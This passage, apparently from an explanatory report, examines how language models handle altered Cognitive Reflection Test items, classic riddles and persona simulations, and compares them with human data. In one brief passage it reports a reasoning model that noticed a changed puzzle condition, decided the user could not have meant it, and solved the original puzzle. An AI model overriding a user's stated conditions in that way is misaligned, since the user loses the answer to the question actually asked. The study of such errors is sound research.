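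In one item, a virus spreads through a city and the number of infected people doubles each day. It takes 6 days to infect everyone, and the question is when half the people were infected. The four forms of this item all follow from one formula. If a quantity grows by a factor of m every d days and reaches its full size on day T, then it had 1/mᵏ of that size on day

t = T − kd.

In the original item, k and d are both 1, so the solver only has to subtract one from the number of days. The table shows whether that shortcut still works in the other forms.

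| Form | Growth | Full size | Fraction asked for | Correct answer | "Subtract one" gives | Mean accuracy, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | Doubles every day | 6 days | 1/2 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 | 86.8% |
| B | Triples every day | 6 days | 1/27 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 5 | 68.5% |
| C | Triples every 3 days | 36 days | 1/27 | 36 − 9 = 27 | 35 | 53.1% |
| D (algebra) | Triples every 3X days | 6Y days | 1/27 | 6Y − 9X | 6Y − 1 | 20.9% |

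The models' scores ranged from 54 to 100 percent on the original items, from 25 to 92 percent on form B, and from 11 to 80 percent on form C. On the algebraic form, GPT-4 had the best score, 29 percent, and GPT-3.5 solved almost none of the items.

Xie and colleagues argue that a computer program does not become less accurate when its input changes, so the numbers in the question must partly determine which method the models use. They also found that mistakes in the steps, such as leaving one out or using a different procedure, made up 83 percent of the errors on form B, 86 percent on form C and 95 percent on form D. Purely arithmetic errors made up no more than 7 percent on any form.

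This fits method recall, but a simpler explanation is that the new numbers make the problems harder. Form B requires the solver to recognize that 27 is 3 × 3 × 3 and go back three days, and form C adds a multiplication. Even a solver with no memorized rule would skip more steps in a longer problem. Counting how many wrong answers matched the "subtract one" column could separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report that count for this experiment.

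The algebraic form also fails for some values of X and Y. If both are 1, the infection triples every 3 days and reaches everyone on day 6. It triples only twice in that time, so a ninth of the city was infected at the start and the share was never 1/27. The formula nevertheless gives day −3 as the day it was 1/27. The expected answer makes sense only if Y is at least one and a half times X, but the item's only condition is that X and Y are numbers.

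The scoring was also looser than the researchers described. They said they counted a reply as correct only if both its steps and its final answer were right. But in one reply they printed as a correct example, GLM-4 wrote that bacteria cover a whole yogurt on the second day and again on the third, then gave the right final answer, that they cover half of it on day 3 out of 4. If the researchers often let such replies pass, the scores measure correct final answers more than sound reasoning.

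Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, released in September 2024, and found that the new numbers did not significantly affect its accuracy. A model that only remembered to subtract one could not have maintained its accuracy. The falling scores of the other five models therefore reflect a limit of those models in mid-2024, which a reasoning model had overcome a month or so later.

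### A different principle in similar words

In the second experiment, Xie and colleagues altered all three types of item so that the remembered method gives a wrong answer, which tests method recall more directly. They again asked the models to think step by step.

For Type 1, the researchers replaced prices with distances. Prices can be added, but the routes from a starting point to two objects can overlap, and a solver must not count the shared stretch twice. For Type 2, they changed working together to walking together. Seven people who walk together cover the same distance as one, whereas seven tailors make more jackets than one. For Type 3, they replaced doubling with a constant daily increase.

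The table gives the mean scores of the five models from the first experiment. The Type 2 means are averages of the scores reported for each model. The last two columns show how many of the errors on altered items came from keeping the original method.

| Type | Correct on original items | Correct on altered items | Errors from the old method, five models | Errors from the old method, o1-preview |
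|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 1.5% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 73.3% | 27.5% | 53% | 68% |
| 3 | 86.8% | 12.5% | 52% | 76% |

The Type 3 scores fell by 74.3 percentage points. (One passage of the paper gives 64.3, which is a misprint.) Across the three types, o1-preview averaged 10 percent correct, compared with about 14 percent for the five older models. o1-preview could adapt to new numbers in a doubling problem, but it usually failed when the problem was no longer about doubling.

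Type 3 provides the best evidence that the models were recalling a method. If the same number of people become infected every day and everyone is infected after 6 days, half are infected after 3. This calculation is easier than any in the first experiment, so lack of skill can't explain an accuracy of 12.5 percent. Depending on the model, 71 to 86 percent of the replies used a method for exponential growth. Of GPT-4's wrong answers, 83 percent were the answer to the original item.

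The correct answer to this altered item, 3 days, is also the intuitive wrong answer to the original. In 2023, Davinci-003 halved the time on 84 percent of the original Type 3 items. It would probably have outscored every model in Xie and colleagues' study by doing the same on the altered items, where halving gives the correct answer. A good score on altered items is therefore evidence of problem solving only if the same model also solves the originals.

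The correct answer to an altered Type 2 item can be the lure from the original. For example, if 7 people walk 7 kilometers together in 7 hours, 4 people need 4 hours to walk 4 kilometers, and 4 hours is the lure in the original item about jackets. GPT-3.5 had the lowest score on the original Type 2 items (51 percent) and the highest on the altered ones (35 percent), while Gemini 1.5 had the highest score on the originals (95 percent) and the lowest on the altered ones (19 percent). GPT-3.5 may have been more flexible, but it had also given the lure on 44 percent of the original items in the 2023 study, so some of its correct answers to the altered items could be the same error.

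### Problems with the altered items

The Type 1 result is the most dramatic but the least trustworthy. Only 11 of 750 answers were correct, and GLM-4 gave 8 of them. Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 solved none of the altered items. Nearly all the answers were wrong in the same way, so the questions themselves may be flawed.

To see how, take the numbers from the pear and the fridge. Suppose the routes to two objects have a combined length of 140 meters, one object is 100 meters farther away than the other, and the routes share a first stretch of s meters. If b is the distance to the nearer object, then counting the shared stretch once gives

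b + (b + 100) − s = 140, so b = 20 + s/2.

If the routes share nothing, b is 20 meters. If the nearer object lies on the way to the farther one, s equals b and b is 40 meters. Any value in between is possible, so the question has a single answer only if it specifies the length of the shared stretch. Xie and colleagues explain that a solver has to deduct this stretch, but not how the solver should know its length. A respondent who assumes separate routes gets 20 meters, the same answer as one who fails to abandon the bat-and-ball method.

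Xie and colleagues' similarity scores also fit poorly with the explanation that similar wording misled the models. The overlap in characters between an altered item and its original averaged 76 percent for Type 1, 84 percent for Type 2 and 89 percent for Type 3. If similarity caused the errors, Type 1 should have been the least misleading, but it had by far the lowest accuracy. Three averages are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the Type 1 items were difficult for some other reason.

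The other two types seem less doubtful. With a constant daily increase, the count reaches half the total in half the time only if it starts near zero. A careful solver might hesitate over that, but it would not lead anyone to subtract one day.

Small ambiguities can still lower scores by many points, as they did in the first run of Jev's control items in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*. The researchers clarified the wording and reran the test. The altered items of 2024 also needed to be clarified and rerun.

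A good human comparison group could have shown whether the questions are clear. Xie and colleagues used five people from their own laboratory, each of whom answered a different fifth of the items. Because only one person answered each item, we can't tell whether people agree on the answers. The five may also have known what the study was about.

The study also didn't test the same calculations in unfamiliar wording. If a model can halve six days in a question about filling a shelf with books but answers five when the question is about a virus, the wording caused the error. It is safe to assume that the models could do the calculation for Type 3, but that assumption isn't safe for the shared routes, where the 1.5 percent could partly reflect a geometry problem that these models found hard however it was worded.

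### Newer models

No published study appears to have given Xie and colleagues' altered items to the models of 2025 or 2026. The closest equivalent is the set of Type 3 controls for Jev from October 2026, in which growth is constant. Jev scored well on both these controls and the original problems. It could not have done so by applying "subtract one" to everything resembling the lily-pad problem, although the listed options made its task easier.

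Tests on other familiar problems cover more of the recent models. The models of 2025 lose little accuracy when only the numbers change. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model settings on variants of GSM8K, the school word problems mentioned earlier. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting lost 1.3 percentage points when the names and numbers changed, 2.6 points when the story changed but the numbers and calculation stayed the same, and 7.6 points with both kinds of change.

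Those variants resemble rewritten CRT items because the solution method stays the same. The small losses are hard to explain if the models are only recalling answers. Even these losses may be overestimates, because Singh and colleagues removed many of the variants on which three other models agreed, leaving a larger share of difficult questions.

Losses are larger when the required method changes. *MATH-Perturb*, a benchmark presented in 2025, altered problems from the MATH collection so that the original solution no longer works. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored 16.5 percentage points lower on these. Some of that drop may come from the new problems being harder. But *MATH-Perturb* also found that models misapplied the old method more often when the prompt included the original problem as an example. The altered question was the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain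 the difference. This is one of the few results showing that familiarity with the original causes errors, not just that the two occur together.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of elementary school problems. Scores often fell by more than half, and by more than 60 percent for leading reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Long written reasoning did not seem to help with the changed problems. On the original problems, the reasoning models had outscored GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered without it, but they did no better on the changed ones. Still, models that did well on the original problems tended to do well on the changed ones (a correlation of about 0.72), which would be hard to explain if the original scores reflected only memory.

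Written reasoning can even lead a model away from the right answer. In the usual Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits produces a growing population. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is permanently infertile, so the population stays the same. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

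That model detected the changed condition but disregarded it, which is a different failure from missing it. Disregarding it may also have been a reasonable guess about what the user wanted, since people who type a near-copy of a famous puzzle have often misremembered it. Some of the researchers' own changes made the intended answer unclear by creating several plausible ones, so they added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution."

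How often researchers find such errors depends heavily on how they choose their puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used well-known puzzles that people had edited to make the solution trivial. The editors were told to check that large models still gave the original solution. In a puzzle about 100 lockers, Gemini answered 10 both before and after the edit. These examples prove that capable models make the error, but they can't show how common it is, because the puzzles were picked for causing it.

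*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and a more systematic set of 149 variants. The best models were nearly perfect on the classics but much worse on the variants, where they often gave the original puzzle's solution. Prompts asking for structured thinking reliably improved the results but did not close the gap.

### Memorized riddles

*The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), the most informative test of recent models, links these errors to memorized text. It took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each one. In one riddle, a horse is tied to a rope 5 meters long and its food is 15 meters away, yet it reaches the food because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. In the altered version, the rope is tied to a post and the food is 3 meters away, so the horse can walk to it.

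Nine models answered every question ten times with extended reasoning off. They got 84.9 percent of the genuine riddles right and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. In 91 percent of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if there were a trick when there was none. People erred in the opposite direction, so the altered riddles were not simply harder. Accuracy fell least for Gemini 3.1 Pro and most for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the problem was not confined to the weaker models.

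To test for memorization, the researchers then gave each model the first 40 percent of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. Models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly, which would be very unlikely if they had not seen them before. The models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88).

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). Recall would explain both results, but general problem solving would not explain the second, since knowing a riddle shouldn't make an easier question harder. These are correlations, however, and the most famous riddles may also be the ones whose altered versions sound strangest.

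One objection is that it makes sense to look for a trick when nearly every text of this form contains one. The researchers accept that this habit may be statistically rational, but reply that a model with the habit is still not checking what the question requires. This matters for the CRT because a high score on familiar items measures the habit and the checking together, and only an altered item separates them.

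The altered riddles can also be ambiguous. In one, a boat is filled with people and has more than one person on board, and the solver must explain how that is possible. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but they found that some altered riddles had other valid, inventive solutions and accepted those in their main analysis. The gap between the original and altered riddles appeared under both scoring rules. The researchers ran all the models without extended reasoning, so the result does not show how reasoning models would do.

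### Evidence of CRT items in the training data

The three original items have circulated widely, which is strong circumstantial evidence that models have seen them. Hagendorff and colleagues suspected this, as did Binz and Schulz, but neither team could check OpenAI's training text.

If a model had memorized the answers, it should do better on the original items than on rewritten ones. GPT-3 got nearly all of both wrong, and the best current models get nearly all of both right. That leaves almost no room for a difference, so the scores can't show whether these models memorized the answers.

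A more direct check is the completion test from *The Riddle Riddle*, which works on any model that will continue a text. A researcher could give a model the opening of the lily-pad problem and see whether it continues with the original figure of 48 days. Another is to search the training text, which is possible for OLMo3, the open model family in which Wen and colleagues tracked CRT preferences during training. No study appears to have published either check for CRT items.

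Finding the exact wording of a CRT question in a model's training data would show that the model has seen the question, but not that its answer came from memory. A search for exact wording would also miss the thousands of school exercises that share the structure of a CRT item but none of its words. These exercises matter most for whether a model is recalling a method.

The altered items will also become less useful as a test once models can train on them. Xie and colleagues said they would publish their questions and results on OSF, the website that already hosts the 150 rewritten items. A model released in 2026 that solved all of their altered items might have learned to check whether a method fits the question, or it might have learned the answers to this set too.

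## How do models compare with people?

People's scores on the CRT depend heavily on who takes it. Frederick's original sample, a common reference point, combined 35 studies conducted over 26 months from January 2003. The 3,428 respondents solved an average of 1.24 of the three problems, or 41 percent. A third of them solved none, and 17 percent solved all three. Group averages ranged from 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to 0.57 at the University of Toledo. The table shows six of the 11 groups.

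| Group | Respondents | Mean score out of 3 | Solved none | Solved all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 61 | 2.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton University | 121 | 1.63 | 18% | 26% |
| Fireworks display in Boston | 195 | 1.53 | 24% | 26% |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1,267 | 1.18 | 31% | 14% |
| Online studies | 525 | 1.10 | 39% | 13% |
| University of Toledo | 138 | 0.57 | 64% | 5% |
| All 11 groups | 3,428 | 1.24 | 33% | 17% |

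In 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 solved 59 percent of the rewritten items, and the human comparison group solved 38 percent. ChatGPT-3.5 probably did not do better than every group of people, though. On the original items, the average was 54 percent at Princeton and 73 percent at MIT, so if the rewritten items are equally hard, its score falls between the two.

Frederick's overall average may be higher than the general public's, because many respondents attended selective universities. The people at the fireworks display took the test in small groups of friends or family, and some may have discussed it before everyone had finished, although Frederick asked them not to.

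### One model and many people

The average score in Frederick's sample hides large differences between people. If every respondent had the same 41.3 percent chance of solving each problem, regardless of how they did on the other two, about 20 percent would have solved none (0.587³) and 7 percent would have solved all three (0.413³). The actual shares were 33 and 17 percent, so some people avoid the lures fairly consistently while others rarely do.

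Asking one model the same questions many times does not reproduce the variety among people. The runs differ only because the model picks tokens partly at random, and often they hardly differ at all. GPT-4, for example, got the same score on the verbal test in all 15 of Barua and colleagues' runs. The 2023 study gave each model 150 CRT items but each person only three.

People also have reasons to hurry. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the main series of surveys, people who took the test once typically spent 52 seconds on its three problems. Those who took it at least seven times spent 27 seconds the first time and 11 seconds the seventh. A model gains nothing by stopping early, although its developers and users can limit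 how much it writes before answering.

This difference in effort may matter less than it seems. *Cognitive reflection test* (Branas Garza, Lenkei and Kujal, 2019) combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries and found that monetary incentives did not affect performance. People who answer 10 cents usually think the problem is easy, so a reward for the correct answer gives them little reason to check theirs.

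The instructions and answer formats often differ too. Frederick's respondents filled in blanks with little guidance, so their average is a poor baseline for models asked to think step by step or choose from a list of options.

### Does familiarity raise human scores?

Contamination affects people as well as models. Thomson and Oppenheimer gave the original CRT to 200 Mechanical Turk workers, and 72 percent said they had seen at least one of the problems before. These workers solved 1.90 problems on average, compared with 1.29 for the rest. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, found a larger gap. The 51 percent of participants who had seen at least one problem averaged 2.36, and the others averaged 1.48.

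In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Stieger and Reips studied 2,272 people of different ages from the general community, 44 percent of whom had done the CRT or a similar task. Those people scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the rest, but they were also younger and better educated, so having seen the problems may not explain the whole difference. Education explained 4.6 percent of the variation in scores, and experience with the task explained 3.1 percent.

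Meyer and colleagues tested the same people repeatedly to separate these influences. The 14,053 workers in their data took the test between one and 25 times from November 2013 to April 2015. Each additional exposure raised the score by an average of only 0.024 problems, whereas comparing people by what they remembered having seen would have suggested a gain of 0.829.

The large discrepancy arises because people who are good at these problems are also more likely to remember them. Among workers who had definitely seen all three problems before, those who said they had seen none averaged 1.10 correct, and those who said they had seen all three averaged 1.97. Both groups had seen every problem at least once, so most of that gap must come from something other than exposure. Scores also changed little when people retook the test. They missed 90 percent of the problems they had missed the previous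 time and solved 95 percent of those they had solved.

These workers usually received no feedback, so the result mainly applies to people who see the questions again without being told the answers. Reading an explanation could help much more. Meyer and colleagues counted over 300 YouTube videos that explain the bat-and-ball problem, and many of Haigh's experienced participants had seen the problems in the media or in school.

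The few workers who improved were those who kept spending time on the test. Their gains carried over to a version with different correct answers, so they had apparently learned a method and not just the answer "5 cents". Meyer and colleagues argue that such improvement may be a sign of reflection, since a person who doubts an answer and looks up the solution is doing much of what the test is meant to measure.

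Researchers also disagree about whether familiarity makes the test less useful for predicting other behavior. Meyer and colleagues found that people's later scores predicted results on other tests, such as the SAT, about as well as their first scores did. But in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a version with changed numbers correlated more strongly with other measures than the original did. In the same study, time spent on Mechanical Turk affected answers to both the original bat-and-ball problem and similar ones.

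Because the repeated tests follow the same people over time, they are better evidence of whether exposure raises scores than the comparisons based on memory. Exposure had little effect in those tests, but this does not imply that it has little effect on language models. A model's training text often contains the problem together with its solution, which is closer to studying an explanation than to seeing an unanswered question again. Meyer and colleagues' argument that learning the answer can show reflection does not apply to models, because a model does not choose to look up the solution.

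### People's answers to less familiar questions

The best recent human data come from *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 473 adults in the UK and the US recruited through Prolific. Each person answered the four CRT-2 questions and four newer ones, mixed with four decoys in random order. After each question except the decoys, the researchers asked whether the person had seen it before.

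In 2016, 17 percent of Thomson and Oppenheimer's ordinary Mechanical Turk workers and 29 percent of those with a special qualification had seen at least one of the four CRT-2 questions. In the 2026 sample, between 41 and 75 percent of people had seen each question. The samples come from different websites, but the CRT-2 has clearly lost much of its novelty.

Far fewer people had seen the newer questions, between 5 and 32 percent depending on the question. In one, a man buys a cow for $800, sells it for $1,000, buys it back for $1,100 and sells it again for $1,300. He makes $200 on each sale, or $400 in total. In another, a snail climbs 3 feet up a 10-foot wall each day and slides back 2 feet each night. It reaches the top on the eighth day, because it starts that day at 7 feet. The tempting wrong answer is 10 days, based on a net gain of 1 foot a day.

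| Questions | Correct | Lure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT-2, as answered | 72.1% | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| CRT-2, adjusted for familiarity | 60.3% | 33.3% | 6.4% |
| Four newer questions | 36.1% | 41.1% | 22.8% |

Only 8 percent of people solved all four newer questions. Familiarity does not explain all of the gap between the two tests, because the newer questions are also harder. Wrong answers other than the intuitive one were common on the newer questions, unlike on Frederick's original items, so a low score does not always mean that a person gave the intuitive answers.

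The adjusted figures estimate how people would have answered if they had never seen any CRT-2 question. They adjust for the number of questions each person recognized, along with age, sex and education. This method has the weakness that Meyer and colleagues identified, because people who remember the questions may also be better at solving them. Weatherhead and colleagues call the link between recognition and answers an association, not a measured effect of exposure. If exposure matters as little as it did on Mechanical Turk, the true lure rate for people new to the CRT-2 is closer to 23 percent than to 33 percent.

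The researchers chose the newer questions from trick questions available online, so the puzzles and their solutions may well be in the models' training data. Only the human results were unpublished, so a model could not have learned from them how often people choose each lure.

### Models in the role of people

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead and colleagues used these human results to test whether models can imitate people who differ in how much they reflect. Some researchers already use language models as simulated participants in surveys and experiments. A simulated population should make roughly the same mistakes as people, so perfect scores count as a failure.

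Each prompt described one person, called a persona, by demographic background, five personality traits, enjoyment of effortful thinking, and a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4. The levels divided the human sample into five groups of roughly equal size by adjusted CRT-2 score. Some runs used the profiles of 471 real participants, while others used 471 artificial profiles with similar relationships between traits.

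The models first described what they would do in two everyday dilemmas. They then answered the eight reflection questions and the decoys in a single reply and filled in two personality questionnaires. Four of the seven runs used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one for each combination of profile type and trait format (numbers or words). Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro each had one run, with artificial profiles and numbers. The researchers chose these three partly because they had sometimes given lures in earlier trials.

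The lure rates for Gemini and DeepSeek in the table are calculated from the reported differences between these models and people. The last column gives the correlation between scores on the two tests.

| Respondents | Lures on CRT-2 | Lures on newer questions | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.3% adjusted, 22.8% as answered | 41.1% | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.3% | 25.5% | 0.88 |
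| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.3% | 15.8% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10.3% | 13.1% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all four runs | 0% | 0% | Undefined, since scores did not vary |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 15,072 reflection questions correctly, including those it answered as the least reflective personas. In a separate check, the researchers varied its temperature from 0 to 1, and it still never gave the intuitive wrong answers. Choosing tokens more randomly did not make its answers vary as people's do, because the model evidently gave the wrong answers almost no probability.

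Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people. On the CRT-2, its lure rate equaled the adjusted human rate but was higher than the unadjusted rate of 22.8 percent. On the newer questions, its lure rate was lower than both human rates. On both tests, its lure rate was highest and lowest on the same questions as people's.

The average also doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 5's personas tended to fall for nearly all of the lures or none of them. Half of the personas answered all four CRT-2 questions correctly, and most of the others solved one or none. Only 20 percent solved two or three, compared with 73 percent of people after the adjustment.

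This is why the correlations between the two tests are so high. Part of the difference from people comes from the shortness of the tests, since luck affects a person's score on four questions. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, which were 0.530 and 0.545 in the human sample:

0.364 / √(0.530 × 0.545) ≈ 0.68

Even with this correction, people's scores on the two tests are less closely related than the personas' scores. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the models turned the assigned level into a general pattern for answering CRT questions. A person's reflection, by contrast, depends on the question, so the same person may get the snail question right but the cow question wrong.

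The models did much better when they only had to describe the persona. The assigned values explained 74 to 93 percent of the variation in the models' answers to the questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking, and 79 to 96 percent for the personality traits. A prompt that describes someone as enjoying hard thinking nearly contains the answer to a question about whether they do, but it doesn't include how that person would answer the question about the snail.

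### Lures with and without thinking

Weatherhead and colleagues also compared models and settings in shorter trials, which they call configuration runs. Each run used the same 150 artificial profiles, with 30 at each reflection level, and produced 1,200 answers to the eight questions. The researchers tested four models both with and without thinking, or long written reasoning.

| Model | Lures with thinking | Lures without thinking |
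|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0% |

With thinking turned off, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro stopped giving most of the lures they gave with it on. Dual-process theory predicts the opposite for people, who should give the lure when they do not stop to think. ChatGPT-4 also showed the opposite pattern in 2023, giving more lures when it had to answer at once.

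The most plausible explanation is that the models needed the extra steps to play their assigned roles. To imitate an unreflective person, a model has to keep track of the assigned level, recognize which wrong answer the question suggests, and write that answer instead of the correct one. Without thinking, these two models seem to have given the correct answer directly. This is an inference from the lure rates, and it does not hold for every model, since thinking made almost no difference to DeepSeek V4-Flash.

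GPT-5.6 Sol barely followed the assigned level on these questions, giving only one lure in 2,400 answers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave lures in 6.1 percent of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave lures on 32.0 percent of the CRT-2 questions and 40.3 percent of the newer ones, within about a percentage point of the human reference rates. It had no full run, so its match with people on the other measures is untested.

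Current models differ so widely that a general statement about "AI participants" is risky. Even a single model's results can vary between runs. With thinking on both times, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the lure in about 29 percent of answers in its full run but 17 percent in the configuration run. The artificial profiles differed slightly, and the model had already written about the two dilemmas in its role in the full run but not in the configuration run.

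Weatherhead and colleagues checked whether the earlier writing affected the answers, but they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave no lures with or without it. Their check therefore can't show whether the earlier writing makes lures more likely in a model that sometimes gives them. Repeating the check with Claude Sonnet 5 would be more informative.

### Is a lure given in role an error?

A person who answers 27 to the question about dirt in a hole has made a mistake, because they were trying to answer correctly. But a model instructed to play an unreflective person is following its instructions if it works out that the hole is empty and then writes 27 because the persona would.

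Several results suggest that many of the lures were performances of this kind. In the three full runs that produced lures, the lure rate fell steeply as the assigned reflection level rose, so the same models could solve the same questions when they played more reflective people. Turning thinking off also improved accuracy, which would be strange if the models were simply failing to solve the problems.

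Another experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives more direct evidence. The researchers selected 100 personas with the two lowest reflection levels and added a sentence to the prompt to tell the model that plausible but wrong intuitive answers were "correct role performance, not errors". The lure rate rose from 0 to 10.2 percent, and half of the personas gave at least one lure.

The added sentence contained no information about the questions, so it could not have made them harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could evidently already produce the lures but did not treat wrong answers as part of the role. Its perfect scores in the main runs may reflect a strong tendency to answer correctly more than an inability to predict people's answers. But even with explicit permission, it gave the lure far less often than people with low reflection scores do.

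Some of the lure answers may not have been deliberate. A description of an unreflective person might make the model more likely to write what such a person would write, without first finding the correct answer. The final answer is "27" either way, so it can't show which process produced it. Researchers could ask the model to step out of its role and answer the same question again, much as Hagendorff and colleagues checked whether a model knew the fact behind a semantic illusion. They could also check whether the correct answer appears before the lure in the thinking text.

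Until someone does this, lures that current models give while playing a persona should not count as evidence that these models have regained GPT-3's intuitive errors. GPT-3 gave lures when researchers asked it the questions without a persona, and current models rarely give them when asked that way.

### Using models in place of human participants

A simulated participant is useful only if it behaves like a person in the way a researcher wants to study, so correct answers can be as much of a problem as wrong ones. If a psychologist used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to try out a new CRT item, every simulated participant would solve it, so the psychologist could not tell whether the item was good or calculate how CRT scores relate to anything else. With Claude Sonnet 5, the average score might look right while the relationships between questions were badly exaggerated.

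The two dilemmas test whether similar distortions appear outside puzzles. In the first, a friend forwards reviews alleging food poisoning at a restaurant where the participant has booked a birthday dinner. In the second, a doctor prescribes a headache medicine, and a popular online doctor then warns that it damages the liver. Three language models labeled the written answers of both people and personas by majority vote. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the three, so it helped label the answers of its own simulated participants.

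In every run, 8 to 11 of the 15 behaviors the researchers counted were more common among the personas than among people by at least 20 percentage points. Fourteen percent of people planned to check hygiene or other official records about the restaurant. The share of personas who did ranged from 46 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 92 percent in one of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs. Sixty-nine percent of people would consult a qualified professional about the medicine, compared with about 99 or 100 percent of personas in every run.

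About 16 percent of people carelessly postponed or refused the medicine, meaning they neither expressed doubt about the video nor said what would settle the matter. In the seven model runs, the share was between 0 and 1.1 percent. A simulated study of how people respond to alarming health claims online would therefore include almost no careless responders, the group it most needs.

The personas also reproduced only some of the links between reflection and behavior. People who solved more of the newer CRT questions were more likely to plan to phone the restaurant, check official records, consult regulators or official guidance about the medicine, ask friends or family about it, and express worry about it. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reproduced three of these five links, and DeepSeek V4-Pro reproduced one. None of the three reproduced the link with asking friends or family. In all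 three, personas with higher scores more often checked the sources cited in the video, a link that people did not show.

Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating a stereotype of a reflective person or following an assistant's habit of recommending authoritative sources. A fixed habit can't be the whole explanation, because personas assigned higher levels of reflection consulted regulators more often in all seven runs. But even the least reflective personas did so in 57 to 78 percent of their answers, compared with 23 to 34 percent for people across all levels.

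These results don't rule out using simulated participants for other purposes. Weatherhead and colleagues note that earlier research found models can predict some average results of social-science experiments, which doesn't require a realistic spread of individual differences. They also tested only prompts, not further training on human answers, which might produce more realistic mistakes. Their human data could be used to check this.

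Any such check would apply only to the model and settings tested. The company that hosted DeepSeek V4-Pro for the study has since withdrawn that version, so other researchers can no longer repeat the run through that service.

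## Does a correct answer show that a model reflects?

Psychologists disagree about whether a correct answer shows reflection even in people. Some think the CRT measures a disposition to check a first answer, while others think it mainly measures mathematical ability. Experiments have also found that many people who answer correctly did not think of a wrong answer first.

### Checking or mathematical ability?

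The checking explanation is that people who answer 10 cents could have solved the problem but didn't make the effort. If so, people who take longer should do better. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 students and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. Correct answers took longer than answers of 10 cents on the bat-and-ball problem, but there was no such difference on the other two items. Some students may have thought hard but lacked the skill to solve the problem, and others may have been good enough at math to solve it quickly.

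In *The false allure of fast lures*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020) argue that CRT items are simply good mathematics problems. They gave 252 Mechanical Turk workers six CRT items, six ordinary math problems with a tempting wrong answer and 12 without one. Workers gave the tempting wrong answer 19 percent of the time on both the CRT items and the ordinary problems that had one.

They then used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate abilities are needed to explain why people who solve one problem tend to solve others. If the CRT measures reflection and the other problems measure math, two abilities should explain the scores clearly better than one. One ability explained the scores almost as well as two, and the two supposed abilities had a correlation of 0.90. In a second study, of 1,286 people preparing for a graduate admissions test, the correlation was 0.92.

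Attali and Bar-Hillel also checked which problems best predicted performance on other reasoning and choice tasks, such as recognizing the gambler's fallacy. Problems that separated strong from weak solvers predicted it well, whether or not they had a popular lure. In the first study, the score on five CRT items and the score on the five best problems without a lure each had a correlation of 0.52 with performance on the other tasks.

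So a person's CRT score is poor evidence of reflection as distinct from mathematical skill. But this doesn't show that people solve the items without checking, because people who are good at math may also be the ones who check. Both studies also mixed CRT items with ordinary math problems, which Attali and Bar-Hillel acknowledge may have made people approach the items more mathematically than usual.

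In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd discusses a 2023 study that also suggests checking matters. Meyer and Frederick told people that the answer 10 cents was wrong. This helped some of them find the correct answer, although it taught them no mathematics. Many others still answered 10 cents.

In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd and Sirota (2021) asked people to think aloud while they solved a verbal CRT that requires no math. Between 69 and 80 percent of correct answers involved reflection, while 72 to 76 percent of lures (the intuitive wrong answers) did not. The full 2023 paper, with 201 participants, also found that most but not all correct answers involved reflection.

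### People who are right at once

In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to answer each bat-and-ball problem twice, first with little chance to deliberate and then without that restriction. Across seven studies, many people who were right the second time had also been right the first time. Bago and De Neys conclude that these people used the extra time to verify a correct intuition.

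Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, used this two-response method to see whether people improve with repetition. Each trial had four steps:

1. The participant saw the first sentence of the problem, then a pattern of four crosses in a three-by-three grid to memorize.
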